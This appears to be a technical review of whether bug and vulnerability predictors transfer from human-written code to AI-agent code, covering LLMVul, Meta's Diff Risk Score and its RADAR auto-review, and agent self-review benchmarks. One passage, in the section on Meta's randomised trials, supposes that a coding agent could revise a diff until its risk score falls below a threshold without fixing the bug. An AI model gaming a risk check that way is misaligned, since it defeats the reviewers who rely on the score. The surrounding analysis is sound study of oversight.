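In *LLMVul*, Farhad and Dass (2026) ask whether detectors trained to find security flaws in single human-written functions still work on functions written by language models. The same question of transfer applies to defect predictors, which look for bugs in commits.

Farhad and Dass's dataset contains 21,430 C and C++ functions from 226 GitHub repositories. The functions come from 1,684 commits, dated from November 2022 to September 2026, whose messages or metadata credit an AI tool. Claude Code accounts for 66% of the functions, and a single repository, Serial-Studio, accounts for 29%. Farhad and Dass checked every function with two static analysers and a set of text patterns. They labelled a function vulnerable if at least two of the three flagged it and safe if none did.

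| Label | Functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 1,540 | 7.2% |
| Safe | 17,211 | 80.3% |
| Uncertain (one of the three flagged it) | 2,679 | 12.5% |

Farhad and Dass propose testing detectors such as LineVul on LLMVul and comparing them with detectors fine-tuned on LLMVul. Nobody appears to have published either result. Farhad and Dass also write that recent work has shown that detectors trained on human code may not generalise to AI code. However, the work they cite for this is PrimeVul, which they list as a dataset of human-written functions, so it cannot show whether detectors generalise to AI code.

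A poor score on LLMVul would be hard to interpret. Labels in the usual human datasets come from publicly reported vulnerabilities, while LLMVul's come from tools that look largely for risky function calls. A detector could lose accuracy because the labels mean something different, even if AI and human code were equally easy to judge. The labels are also uncertain. Farhad and Dass checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable and report an agreement of κ = 0.79, but this measures how far they agreed with each other, not how often the tools were right. They checked none of the functions labelled safe, and they cite a study in which six static analysers together found only 7.6% of the proven vulnerabilities in AI-generated programs.

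Detectors can also fail badly without a switch from human to AI code. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) tested trained detectors on a benchmark of more recent vulnerabilities, and their F1 scores were between 3.5% and 8.7%. Two detectors flagged nearly every function, and only about 2% of their warnings were right. If such a detector scored 5% on LLMVul, the score would be little evidence about AI code. A fair comparison would take human functions from the same repositories and years, label them with the same three tools, and test the detector on both the human and AI functions.

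### An experiment that would measure transfer

A test of whether defect predictors transfer from human commits to agent commits should vary only the type of author, as far as possible. This requires repositories where people and agents both committed regularly during the same months.

Keeping the repositories the same matters because a change of project can greatly reduce accuracy on its own. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) found that vulnerability detectors lost over 35 percentage points of accuracy under distribution shift, with the sharpest losses between projects. Functions from a later period were furthest from the training data in the model's embeddings, yet accuracy fell less on them than on functions from other projects. Measuring how unusual agent commits look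 is therefore no substitute for testing the predictor on labelled bugs.

The period must match too, because predictors degrade over time even on human commits, as McIntosh and Kamei showed in a 2018 study that the *KG-Commit* paper cites. Keshavarz and Nagappan published the 106,674 ApacheJIT commits in 2022, before coding agents were common. Training on those commits and testing on recent agent commits would change the project, the period and the author all at once.

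Researchers would train on the earlier commits in each repository and test on the later ones, keeping all commits from one pull request on the same side of the split. They would build three training sets, one of human commits, one of agent commits, and one split evenly between the two. The sets must be the same size because many repositories have far more human commits, and more data usually makes a better predictor. All commits need the same follow-up period and labelling method, and researchers would need to check a sample of labels from each group by hand, because different label errors could look like a transfer failure.

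The SZZ comparison in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* shows that such labels can be built. The accuracy of the paper's labels is unknown because its repositories have no developer-confirmed record of bugs.

Each of the three predictors then scores the same human and agent test commits. The AUC values below are invented.

| Training commits | Tested on human commits | Tested on agent commits |
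|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Agent | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Half human, half agent | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The human-trained predictor scores 0.10 lower on agent commits than on human commits, and 0.06 of that drop comes from training on the wrong group. The other 0.04 arises because these agent commits are harder to rank with the available features. Even a predictor trained on agent commits reaches only 0.76 on them, and without that comparison the whole drop would look like transfer loss. The mixed predictor recovers most of the 0.06 and scores only 0.01 lower than the human-trained predictor on human commits.

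Comparing the full predictor with a baseline that uses only the size of the change shows how much transferred besides the link between size and bugs. LApredict, which Shahini and colleagues tested for calibration, would be a suitable baseline. *Defect Identification, Categorization, and Repair* cites a study in which deep-learning predictors did not reliably beat it. If LApredict trained on human commits scored 0.69 on agent commits and the full predictor scored 0.70, little besides the size link would have transferred.

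Researchers should run every comparison with and without the author features. If dropping these features lowers the human-trained predictor's AUC on human commits but raises it on agent commits, what the predictor learned from them does not transfer to agents. Researchers should also report results separately for agents with their own accounts and agents that commit under a developer's name, because the author features have different values in the two cases.

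Besides AUC, a transfer study should report, for each agent, the share of bug-inducing commits that reviewers would reach if they followed the predictor's ranking and stopped after 20% of the changed lines. It should also compare predicted and observed bug rates for different kinds of commits. Together, these measures would help identify which kinds of shift occur between human and agent commits.

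| Result on agent commits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The human-trained predictor ranks them as well as the agent-trained one, but all its odds are wrong by about the same factor | Prior shift |
| The commits have different sizes or spread, but the human-trained predictor's probabilities are right for each kind of commit | Covariate shift |
| The agent-trained predictor ranks them clearly better, and the human-trained one overestimates some kinds of commits and underestimates others | Concept shift |
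| The agent-trained predictor's advantage disappears when both leave out author features | Concept shift mainly in the author features |
| Neither predictor does much better than chance | Uninformative features or poor labels |

Calibration results are essential because AUC depends only on how a predictor ranks commits. In the earlier example of missed places and nonexistent names, the six-file commit was riskier than the one-file commit for both people and agents. A human-trained predictor and an agent-trained one would rank the two commits the same way and have equal AUCs, even though the human-trained one underestimated the risk of the one-file commit by a factor of ten.

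AUC can also be lower on agent commits when every predicted probability is correct. In the earlier example, where people and agents differed only in their mix of small and large commits, a predictor that assigns each size its true risk has an AUC of 0.70 on the human commits and 0.66 on the agent commits. The AUC is lower on the agent commits because few of them are large, so more of the comparisons are between commits of the same size. Retraining on agent commits would not raise it.

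Even an apparent concept shift might come from the tasks that people give to agents, so researchers should repeat the analysis separately for features, fixes and other types of work, which requires a large sample. The existing SZZ comparison has 2,275 merged pull requests in each group. If researchers kept 30% for testing and 20% of those introduced a bug, the test set would have about 680 agent pull requests, including about 137 that introduced a bug. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.75 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.80, precise enough to detect a large drop in AUC for agents as a group.

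That dataset would be too small to test each agent separately, because Codex dominates it. The other four agents would have around 60 test pull requests each, with about 12 bugs, and the interval for one of them would run from about 0.58 to 0.92. With 2,000 test commits per agent and the same bug rate, the interval would run from 0.72 to 0.78.

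## Risk scores applied to agent-written changes at Meta

Meta already uses a defect predictor to help decide which agent-written changes can skip human review, although transfer has not been tested directly. Its Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a diff (a change proposed for merging) is to cause a severe production incident. Most bugs never cause such an incident, and Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) report in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* that only about two diffs in a thousand do.

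### What the Diff Risk Score predicts

Meta first used risk models to relax code freezes, periods such as the holiday shopping season when engineers could not merge most changes. Previously, experts listed the parts of the code base to protect. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, calculated that this list would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of incidents. A logistic regression that held back the same number of changes would have caught 60.8%. Meta used the regression in the winter 2023 freeze and held back 16% of changes. Engineers merged 42% more changes than in the previous year's freeze, and incidents fell by 52%, though other conditions may have differed between the two winters.

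Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, then compared the regression with language models. The training data came from one organisation within Meta and contained 855,282 diffs closed between January 2022 and early May 2023, of which 1,981 had caused incidents. Meta's experts identify the diff behind each incident by hand, so these labels avoid many of SZZ's errors. The test data contained about 181,000 later diffs, running to October 2023, and 305 incidents. Coding agents were not yet common, so the results mainly describe human-written changes.

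The table gives the share of incidents that each model would have caught by holding back the riskiest 5%, 10% or 50% of diffs.

| Model | 5% held back | 10% held back | 50% held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| StarBERT, fine-tuned on incidents | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, fine-tuned on incidents | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, with a separate classifier | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
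| iDiffLlama-13B, fine-tuned on incidents | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

The best model, iDiffLlama, was smaller than iCodeLlama but had also been trained on Meta's past diffs. Most of its warnings would still have been false alarms. At the 5% level, Meta would have held back about 9,050 diffs to catch 80 incidents, or about 113 diffs per incident.

Abreu and colleagues also tested iDiffLlama on a second organisation within Meta, without retraining it. It caught 21.9%, 39.4% and 88.8% of that organisation's 160 incidents at the three levels, more than the regression already in use there. This is good evidence that the model transfers between two groups of human developers who share tools and a review process, but it doesn't test whether the model transfers from human-written to agent-written code.

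The 2024 figures are out of date. Meta wrote in August 2025 that the score used a fine-tuned Llama model and had 19 uses, including choosing reviewers and deciding which tests to run. Two Meta papers from July 2026 describe different versions, one based on iDiffLlama and the other on Llama3-70B. Neither repeats the 2024 comparison with a newer model, so the current score has no comparable accuracy figure.

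In the paper on Llama3-70B, Liu, Jabre and colleagues also tested whether the score can show reviewers where to look. They highlighted the code that the model attended to most and compared it with lines that experts had blamed for past incidents. Highlighting the top two blocks of changed code covered at least one blamed line in 53.85% of diffs, while marking about a quarter of the changed lines. The published percentages suggest a sample of only about 26 diffs. Of 55 responses from engineers, 48 were negative. Some engineers complained that the tool highlighted tests, generated code or boilerplate. This could be a larger problem in agent-written changes if agents add more of these than people do.

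### Whether the score uses author features

In 2024, the regression's inputs included the number of diffs the author had landed and whether the author had created the file. Other inputs included the number of files, the size of the edit relative to the file, the code's complexity, and whether the file or its folder had caused an incident before. The language models received only the diff's title, code and test plan, which lists the commands the author ran to check the change. Like the Prime Video model in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, they had no author features.

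The inputs to the current score are less clear. In the June 2024 slides *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk Using LLMs in Release Deployment*, Abreu said that Meta planned to replace the regression with iDiffLlama, which would have removed the author features. But Abreu, Murali and colleagues describe adding the language model's score to the regression as another input, which would keep those features. In its 2025 account, Meta says that the score uses "metadata" as well as code, but doesn't list the metadata. The review screen shown by Liu, Jabre and colleagues lists the language model's prediction and the files' incident history as separate reasons for a warning. That fits a combined model, but doesn't establish that the author's history is still an input.

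If it is, an agent's score could depend on the account it uses, as in the earlier example with a shared bot account. A file's incident history doesn't have this problem because it stays the same no matter who edits the file next.

### How an agent's change can land without human review

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that diffs per developer rose 51% in a year, and attributes over 80% of that growth to agentic AI. Significant lines of code per human-landed diff rose 105.9%. If both figures describe the same developers, each now produces about three times as much code for review. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same period.

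Meta's response is RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which reviews some changes automatically and sends the rest to people. One of its main sources of agent-written changes is RACER, an agent that follows prepared prompts, called "runbooks", for particular kinds of task. Given a runbook for removing unused code, for example, RACER edits the code in an isolated environment, runs checks and submits a diff. The diff then passes through three stages.

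RADAR's source check identifies the diff as bot-authored and looks up the runbook behind it. Over the previous 60 days, that runbook must have caused no production incidents, had low rates of reverts and human rejections, and landed a minimum number of diffs. A daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 diffs keeps the runbook from flooding the code base. RADAR also excludes open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting controls, and diffs that require additional reviews.

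Each runbook has its own record, so two runbooks that make identical edits can be treated differently if one has a history of reverts. This avoids giving every task the combined history of a shared bot account. The strength of a clean record as evidence depends on how many changes it covers and how often failures would be expected.

RADAR compares each diff's risk score with a threshold for the diff's source. Thresholds are percentiles, so a 50% threshold admits the half of diffs with the lowest scores.

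| Source | Diffs that pass the score check | Evidence about the source |
|---|---|---|
| Approved RACER runbook | Safest 50% | 60-day record |
| Other RACER runbooks and AI bots | Safest 20% | 60-day record for runbooks; approved set-up for other tools |
| Human author | Safest 5% by default | Job role, on-call duty and, for interns, time employed |
| Deterministic code-editing tool | No score check | Prior approval of the tool's edit |

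The looser threshold for approved runbooks doesn't show that agents write safer code than people, because a runbook has a narrow task and a record on that task, while a human author may submit almost anything. Organisations within Meta can change the thresholds. One, which the paper calls OrgA, has a threshold for bot diffs so loose that OrgA effectively bypasses the score and relies on the language-model review. But the paper elsewhere gives OrgA's threshold for approved runbooks as 50%, so the exact arrangement is unclear.

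Abreu and colleagues trained their models on five harmless diffs for every incident, so a raw probability of 50% would correspond to a true risk of about 1%. This miscalibration doesn't affect percentile thresholds when RADAR uses only the ranking. But the score a diff needs to pass still depends on which diffs Meta ranks together. If Meta ranks human and agent diffs together and 70% of the agent diffs fall in the safest half, a 50% threshold admits 70% of the agent diffs.

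A separate language model reads the diff and classifies each edit. Removing unused code, adding tests, changing formatting and refactoring without changing behaviour count as safe. The model must report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and find no risk signal, such as a logic error, a security flaw or a large structural change.

RADAR sends the diff to human review if it fails any stage. Otherwise, RADAR lands it after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

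Human-written diffs go through similar checks on a separate path. A diff that passes can land immediately and be reviewed by a person afterwards. If it also passes a stricter second check, it can skip that review. RADAR's results therefore include changes by both people and agents.

### Outcomes of the automated reviews

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 when Adams and colleagues collected their data. RADAR's revert rate was one third of the rate for other diffs, and its production-incident rate was one fiftieth. At a typical rate of two incidents per thousand diffs, one fiftieth would be four per 100,000.

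Both rates are calculated over all reviewed diffs, including the 203,570 that RADAR did not land. Diffs that never landed could not have caused an incident or needed a revert. If none of the 203,570 landed by another route, counting only landed diffs would multiply both rates by 1.6. The revert rate would then be slightly over half the rate for landed diffs outside RADAR, instead of a third, and the incident rate would be about one thirty-first, instead of one fiftieth. The increase could be smaller, because people may have reviewed and landed many of those diffs.

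Adams and colleagues also report that loosening the risk threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50% increased automation without making changes less safe. RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible diffs under the looser threshold, but the paper doesn't give the earlier approval rate. Its incident and revert rates combine all the diffs reviewed throughout the rollout, so readers can't tell from them whether the diffs added by the looser threshold were riskier.

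The median time in review was 35% lower than for human-reviewed diffs. The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in median time to close, which is impossible because a time cannot fall by more than 100%.

### Why these outcomes do not establish transfer

RADAR's low incident rate is evidence that Meta can automate some reviews safely, but it doesn't show that the Diff Risk Score works on agent-written changes. Suppose that, regardless of score, approved agent tasks cause one incident per 25,000 changes and other changes cause one per 500. RADAR could then have one fiftieth of the usual incident rate even if the score were random, because the approved tasks were less risky to begin with.

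The 2024 test gives a rough idea of how much the score might contribute on its own. The half of diffs that iDiffLlama rated safest contained 11.5% of the incidents, so their incident rate was about one eighth of the rate in the riskier half and about a quarter of the average. These reductions are large, but much smaller than a drop to one fiftieth. A newer model and the stricter thresholds for some sources may explain part of the gap. The source checks, the language-model review and the choice of tasks probably explain much of the rest.

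The difference between the revert and incident rates fits this explanation. A change that deletes unused code or edits a log message may need to be reverted even if it could not cause a severe incident. If RADAR selects many such changes, its incident rate could fall much further than its revert rate. Neither rate includes bugs that engineers fix without a revert or an incident report.

Testing whether the score transfers to agent-written changes also requires outcomes for the changes it rates as risky. RADAR sends those changes to human reviewers, who may correct or reject them. If few of the changes later cause incidents, the score may have overestimated their risk, or the reviewers may have fixed or blocked the dangerous ones.

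Adams and colleagues also did not assign diffs to RADAR at random. They acknowledge that the mix of eligible diffs may have changed during the rollout, and that some diffs counted as human-written contain AI-generated code. RADAR classifies every diff by source, but the paper does not break down its safety results by author. It does not report separate revert rates for people and agents, or what share of the incidents caused by agents' diffs the score caught.

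Agents' runbook changes may also be a small part of the total. RACER was landing about 3,000 diffs a week, or 600 per working day, while RADAR reviewed up to 25,000 diffs a day. Other tools that use language models also supplied AI-written changes, but the paper doesn't report how many. So even if the rate across all 535,290 diffs is low, the rate among RACER's could be much higher.

OrgA could provide a better test. Meta gives every diff a risk score, and if OrgA bypasses the threshold for bots, agent changes with both low and high scores can land there without human review. Meta could group those changes by score and compare their revert rates. If the rate rises with the score, the score is useful for ranking at least this selected group of agent changes, which excludes those the language-model reviewer rejected. Incidents would be too rare to give a quick answer, since 100,000 changes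 would produce only about four at the rate estimated above.

### Randomised trials of risk warnings

Meta has run randomised trials of a different use of the score, drawing more human attention to risky changes. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (2026), Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues studied 15,794 diffs with scores in the riskiest 5%. Half went through the usual review. For the other half, Meta assigned an extra recommended reviewer and showed a warning if the author tried to land the diff without resolving the risk. Authors could bypass the warning by giving a reason.

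Over five weeks, the intervention had these relative effects:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Authors abandoned the diff | +13.1% |
| Final version scored below the high-risk threshold | +9.6% |
| Review comments | +6.2% |
| Versions of the diff | +4.9% |
| Time from publication to landing | +0.45% |

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the warning and the additional reviewer changed people's behaviour. The trial did not test the score's accuracy, because every diff had a high score and the researchers did not compare incidents between the two groups. If the incident rates from the 2024 test still applied, each group would have had about 70 incidents, enough to detect a reduction of around a third but not a small one.

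A second trial compared two ways of choosing the additional reviewer for 5,372 diffs in the riskiest 2.5%. The new method favoured people who had worked closely with the author and knew the files. These reviewers made 9.9% more comments and accepted 7.8% more diffs than those chosen by the old method. Final risk scores and the rate at which authors abandoned their diffs did not differ significantly between the two methods.

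The fall in risk scores in the first trial is also hard to interpret, because an author can lower a score without making the code safer. Meta's review screen recommends smaller changes and more detailed test plans. Splitting a change can lower the scores without altering the combined code. A longer test plan could also affect the language model's prediction even if the author did no more testing, because the plan is one of the model's inputs.

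Neither trial gives separate results for agent-written changes. If a team told an agent to revise a diff until its score fell below the threshold, the agent could quickly try many versions and find one that lowered the score without fixing the bug. To learn whether warnings improve agents' code, Meta would need to compare incidents or confirmed bugs after the changes landed.

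## Adapting a predictor to agent authors

A team that already runs a defect predictor can remove the inputs that agents distort, adjust the scores, or train the model on agent commits. These options correct for different shifts and need very different numbers of bug labels. Nobody appears to have compared them on agent commits, so the arguments for each rely on how it works and on studies of human commits.

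### Options and the labels they need

A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten bug-inducing commits for each coefficient a logistic regression estimates. The label counts below are calculated from this rule for the fourteen standard features, assuming that 15% of agent commits introduce a bug.

| Option | Shift it repairs | Labelled agent commits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the author features and retrain | Concept shift in those features | None | Loses what experience adds on human commits |
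| Recalibrate scores on agent commits | Prior shift | About 130 | Leaves the ranking of agent commits unchanged |
| Train on both groups together | Covariate shift | No minimum | Learns an average of the two groups' risks |
| Add an authorship indicator with interactions | All three | About 1,000 | Must know who wrote each commit |
| Fit a separate model for agents | All three | About 1,000, more for larger models | Discards the human commits |

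A team that drops the author features has to retrain the predictor without them, since setting them to zero would score every agent as a newcomer. The team could also drop the commit message, since agents write much longer messages than humans do. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* cites a test on human commits in which DeepJIT kept 85% to 90% of its performance using only the code.

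Recalibration can apply the prior-shift formula or fit both coefficients of Platt scaling. An authorship indicator goes further, because it becomes part of the model:

z = β₀ + β·x + A·(γ₀ + γ·x)

The indicator A is 1 for agent commits and 0 for human ones. The coefficient γ₀ raises or lowers the risk of all agent commits, and the interactions γ let each feature have a different effect for agents. Without interactions, the indicator can only multiply every agent commit's odds of a defect by the same factor. The earlier example of missed places and nonexistent names shows why this may not be enough. The table gives the scores each model would learn from equal numbers of the four kinds of commit.

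| Commit | True risk | Both groups, no indicator | Indicator only | Indicator and interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, one file | 1% | 5.5% | 5% | 1% |
| Person, six files | 21% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Agent, one file | 10% | 5.5% | 6% | 10% |
| Agent, six files | 15% | 18% | 19% | 15% |

The indicator alone barely changes the scores, because the two groups have similar overall bug rates. Both models without the interaction also give people's commits worse scores than a model trained only on those commits would.

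In a logistic regression without a penalty, interacting the agent indicator with every feature is equivalent to fitting separate models for human and agent commits. The combined model helps when labels are scarce, because a penalty on large values of γ keeps the agent coefficients close to the human ones until there is enough agent data to show a difference. A random forest can fit the interactions without having them specified if the indicator is among its inputs, but it needs enough agent commits to split on.

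One indicator for all agents may be too coarse. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports signs of hardcoded credentials, such as passwords written into the code, in 0.9% of agent pull requests and 2.2% of human ones. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Code and 0.5% for both Codex and Cursor. For this weakness, a shared indicator would lower the predicted risk for Claude Code when it should raise it. Separate interactions for five products would need about 5,000 labelled commits by the same rule of thumb.

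### Learning continually from both groups

A continually retrained predictor keeps learning after deployment. It scores each commit on arrival, and the commit then waits in a queue for a label. If developers trace a bug to the commit, it immediately becomes a buggy training example. If they find none within a set period, it becomes a clean example, but its label changes to buggy if they find one later.

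*Cross-Project Online Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction* (Tabassum, Minku and Feng, 2022), a University of Birmingham study, used this procedure to examine whether data from other projects help predict defects. It covered ten open-source projects, with a 90-day waiting period, and nine projects at a Chinese software company, with a 30-day waiting period. All the commits predate coding agents. The score is the G-mean, which is the square root of the product of two shares: buggy commits flagged and clean commits passed. Random guessing gets 50%.

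The table averages the results for one of the study's two learning algorithms over nine open-source projects. It leaves out JGroups, whose history began before any other project could supply training data. The last column weights each period by its number of commits.

| Training data | Start of project | Sudden drops | Stable periods | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own project only | 36% | 49% | 68% | 62% |
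| Other projects only, never updated | 48% | 46% | 48% | 49% |
| One classifier per project, averaged | 41% | 52% | 59% | 57% |
| All projects in one classifier | 54% | 61% | 70% | 67% |
| All projects, dissimilar commits filtered out | 56% | 63% | 71% | 68% |

Tabassum and colleagues report gains of up to 54 percentage points over training on own-project data at the start of a project, and up to 37 points during sudden drops in the own-project classifier's performance. They defined both periods as times when that classifier did badly, so these comparisons favour the alternatives. Over the whole history, the best method gained about six points on average.

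The gains also depended on having enough data from the target project. The company's projects had only 323 to 1,030 commits apiece, and random guessing beat every method over each project's whole history.

If we treat agent commits as the project's own data and human commits as data from other projects, the results favour keeping the human commits and adding agent commits as their labels arrive. Never updating the predictor gave the worst results. Averaging classifiers also did poorly, but this is weak evidence against a separate model for agents, because the target project's classifier had only one vote in ten. The first row is a closer comparison for a model trained only on agent commits.

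Filtering outside commits matters when they differ greatly from the target project's. Early in the Spring-Integration project, 82% of the outside commits came from JGroups, where authors had an average of 4,790 earlier changes, compared with 1,039 in Spring-Integration. Merging all the commits lowered the G-mean from 27% to 24%, but filtering raised it to 39%. The filter keeps an outside commit only if it resembles recent commits from the target project with the same label. Shared bot accounts could create similar gaps in experience between human and agent commits. A team could use the same filter to compare human commits with recent agent commits, though nobody appears to have tried it.

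In *CodeFlowLM*, Monteiro, Cabral and Oliveira (2025) applied continual learning to a model that takes code as input. They fine-tuned CodeT5+ further after every 50 commits, using the changed code, the commit message and the fourteen standard features. They waited 90 days before treating a commit as clean. The comparison method, BORB, periodically retrains simpler models from scratch.

Across 19 Java projects, again with human commits, CodeFlowLM had an average G-mean of 54% and BORB 50% when trained on each project's own data. Adding data from other projects raised the averages to 68% and 55%. The added data improved CodeFlowLM's average more than switching from BORB to CodeFlowLM did. The "up to 68%" improvement in the abstract is a relative gain in one project, where the G-mean rose from 35% to 59%. The Birmingham gains are in percentage points, so the two headline figures are not comparable.

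CodeFlowLM did worse than BORB on commons-collections, where only one of the first 300 examples was buggy. With own-project data, its G-mean was 18%, compared with 48% for BORB. Monteiro and colleagues note that incremental fine-tuning can leave traces of early "clean" labels in the model even after a bug is found and the labels are corrected, although they think the effect is usually small. A team that starts with a few hundred agent commits, whose bugs are mostly still undiscovered, could face the same problem.

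### When the model behind an agent changes

If a vendor replaces the model behind an agent's account every four months, and the team waits three months after each commit for a clean label, only the commits from a model's first month have clean labels by the time it is replaced. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, all the clean labels are for commits by retired models.

The waiting procedure also makes a new model version look worse than it is. Suppose a version makes 1,000 commits in its first two months, and developers trace bugs to 50 of them. The training data contain those 50 buggy commits and no clean ones, because the other 950 are still in the waiting period. A predictor with an indicator for the model version would learn that the new version always introduces bugs. A team can avoid this by withholding a version's bug labels until clean labels are available for commits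 of the same age.

Changing an agent's model can have a large effect on how well it reviews code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a review agent caught 47.7% of known bugs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.9% with Claude Opus 5. No published study appears to have measured how a model update changes the bug risk of the commits an agent writes.

Monteiro and colleagues describe two methods that reduce the wait for labels, both developed on human commits. With HumLa, developers inspect flagged commits immediately and record whether they contain a bug. Low-scoring commits get no labels this way, so a team would also need to inspect a random sample of them. PBSA monitors changes in the predictor's own outputs on unlabelled commits. It can react within days, but it cannot detect that a new coding model makes more mistakes in commits with the same features.

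### What could replace experience

For agents, a team can replace EXP and SEXP with more direct information about how a change was made. Nobody appears to have tested any of the following features in a defect predictor for agent commits.

| Feature | What it would indicate | Closest existing use |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The agent's general ability | None found |
| Task type | The usual risk of this kind of work | One input to the Prime Video model |
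| The source's record | How often similar changes failed | RADAR's 60-day check, which controls eligibility rather than the score |
| Tests run after the last edit | Whether the agent checked the final code | Test plans in the text that Meta's risk model reads |
| Files read before editing | What the agent knew about the affected code | None found |
| Steering developer's history | Whether a person is likely to catch a mistake | The standard experience features, for human authors |

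The share of dependent files an agent reads before editing could replace SEXP. Suppose an agent changes a function that eight other files use. If it read six of them first, the value is 6/8, or 0.75, whichever account the agent commits under. A low value would suggest that the agent may have missed places that also need changing, which is the risk with scattered changes. The team has to save the agent's session logs to calculate this, because git doesn't record which files were read. The feature could also mislead, because an agent may read more files when a task is difficult, and more reading could then go with more bugs.

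Tests should count only if they ran after the last edit and executed the changed lines. Even then, an agent that misunderstood the task may have written a test with the same misunderstanding. The team should count the steering developer's handwritten changes separately from the agent changes that developer launched, since the author field may combine them.

### How much a clean record proves

A source's record is the easiest of these features to misread, because serious failures are rare. If each change fails with probability p and the changes are independent, the chance of no failures in n changes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

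p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Changes without an incident | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 75,000 | 0.004% |

At Meta's average rate of about two severe incidents per thousand diffs, a source would have a 55% chance of making 300 changes without a severe incident. A team that approved every source with such a record would therefore approve more than half of the sources with an average incident rate. A clean record is more informative about common failures. If 2% of changes normally need a revert, an average source has only a 0.2% chance of making 300 changes without a revert.

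An agent's changes also may not be independent. If it makes 300 similar edits in ten batches, and each batch works or fails as a whole, the record contains only ten trials. The bound on the failure rate is then 26% per batch. A model update further weakens the record as evidence.

As a predictor input, a short record should count for little. One way to do this is to combine it with the average rate r:

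adjusted rate = (failures + m·r) / (changes + m)

Here m is the weight given to the average, measured in changes. With r at 0.2% and m at 500, 300 clean changes lower the estimate only to 0.125%.

### Verification evidence in pull requests

Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, tried to measure whether pull requests contain evidence that someone checked the change. They compared 1,454 agent pull requests with human ones from the same repositories, matched by date and approximate size. In each pull request, their tool looked for four kinds of work, each paired with a corresponding check, such as changed program logic with a unit test. The tool used a language model to judge three of these pairs and a fixed rule to judge the unit-test pair from the changed files and the names of existing tests.

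The middle columns show the share of relevant pull requests in which the tool found the work but no corresponding check. The last column shows how often the tool agreed with the final human labels on a sample of 25 pull requests.

| Work and check | Agents | People | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement and acceptance | 64.8% | 74.0% | 4% |
| System design and system test | 56.8% | 70.1% | 32% |
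| Architecture and integration test | 61.2% | 64.5% | 60% |
| Program logic and unit test | 42.3% | 48.4% | 44% |

Dautovi and Wu had expected agents to leave out checks more often, but the tool's results showed the opposite. Before the study, they had set a requirement of 80% agreement, which the tool failed to meet on all four pairs. The two human raters also agreed little better than chance (κ = 0.154), so their labels are a poor standard. When the researchers scored 19 pull requests three times each, 25% of the comparisons between runs differed.

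Presentation may explain part of the agents' advantage. Agents linked an issue in 29.7% of pull requests and people in 11.6%. Adjusting for issue links, added tests and size reduced the difference between agents and people in complete pairs of work and check. The difference shrank by 34% to 60% for the three kinds of pair that the language model judged, and disappeared for the pair decided by the rule.

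The study doesn't test whether verification evidence predicts later bugs. Some of the signals also vary too much between agents to measure care. Codex linked an issue in 1.0% of its pull requests and Copilot in 80.7%, so a predictor that used issue links would partly be identifying the agent. Running the tests and recording which changed lines they execute would give the predictor a more reliable input than asking a language model whether a pull request looks verified.

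### The agent's own review

An agent could also review its own change and report whether it expects a bug. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*. They collected pairs of pull requests in which the second fixed a bug introduced by the first. In some pairs, the developer had named the first pull request in the fix. In others, the researchers traced it with SZZ and had a language model check the result.

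They then ran the tests from both pull requests to confirm that the defect was present after the earlier one and gone after the later one. Of 11,609 candidate pairs, 492 passed every check. The benchmark, Foresight-SWE, uses 212 of these, from 35 repositories. The median time between the two pull requests in a pair was 88 days.

Eleven models received the original tasks without being told about the defects. The five closed models, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, ran in Codex or Claude Code, and the six open-weight models ran in a simpler agent program. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% without the defect. Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 24.5% without the defect. The benchmark contains only tasks on which a person had introduced a defect, so these figures are not ordinary bug rates.

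Five of the models also attempted the later repair after being given a description of the problem. They succeeded in 91.2% of cases, so the main difficulty was noticing the defect. For three models, Patel and colleagues added a step in which the agent reviewed its patch and fixed any defects it found. The table converts their percentages to numbers of tasks out of 212.

| Model | Completed, before and after review | Completed without the later defect, before and after |
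|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 179, 148 | 39, 51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 165, 145 | 52, 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 127, 121 | 36, 39 |

The number of defect-free solutions rose for all three models with review tools, although Patel and colleagues write in their introduction that it did not. The review also broke working code. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 12 more solutions avoided the later defect, but 31 fewer completed the original task.

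The study reports neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate, because the agents edited their patches during the review and the researchers counted only the outcomes. A predictor needs both rates. Suppose a change has a 15% risk of a bug and the agent's review flags 60% of buggy changes. A warning then raises the risk to 51% if the review also flags 10% of clean changes, but only to 17.5% if it flags 50% of them.

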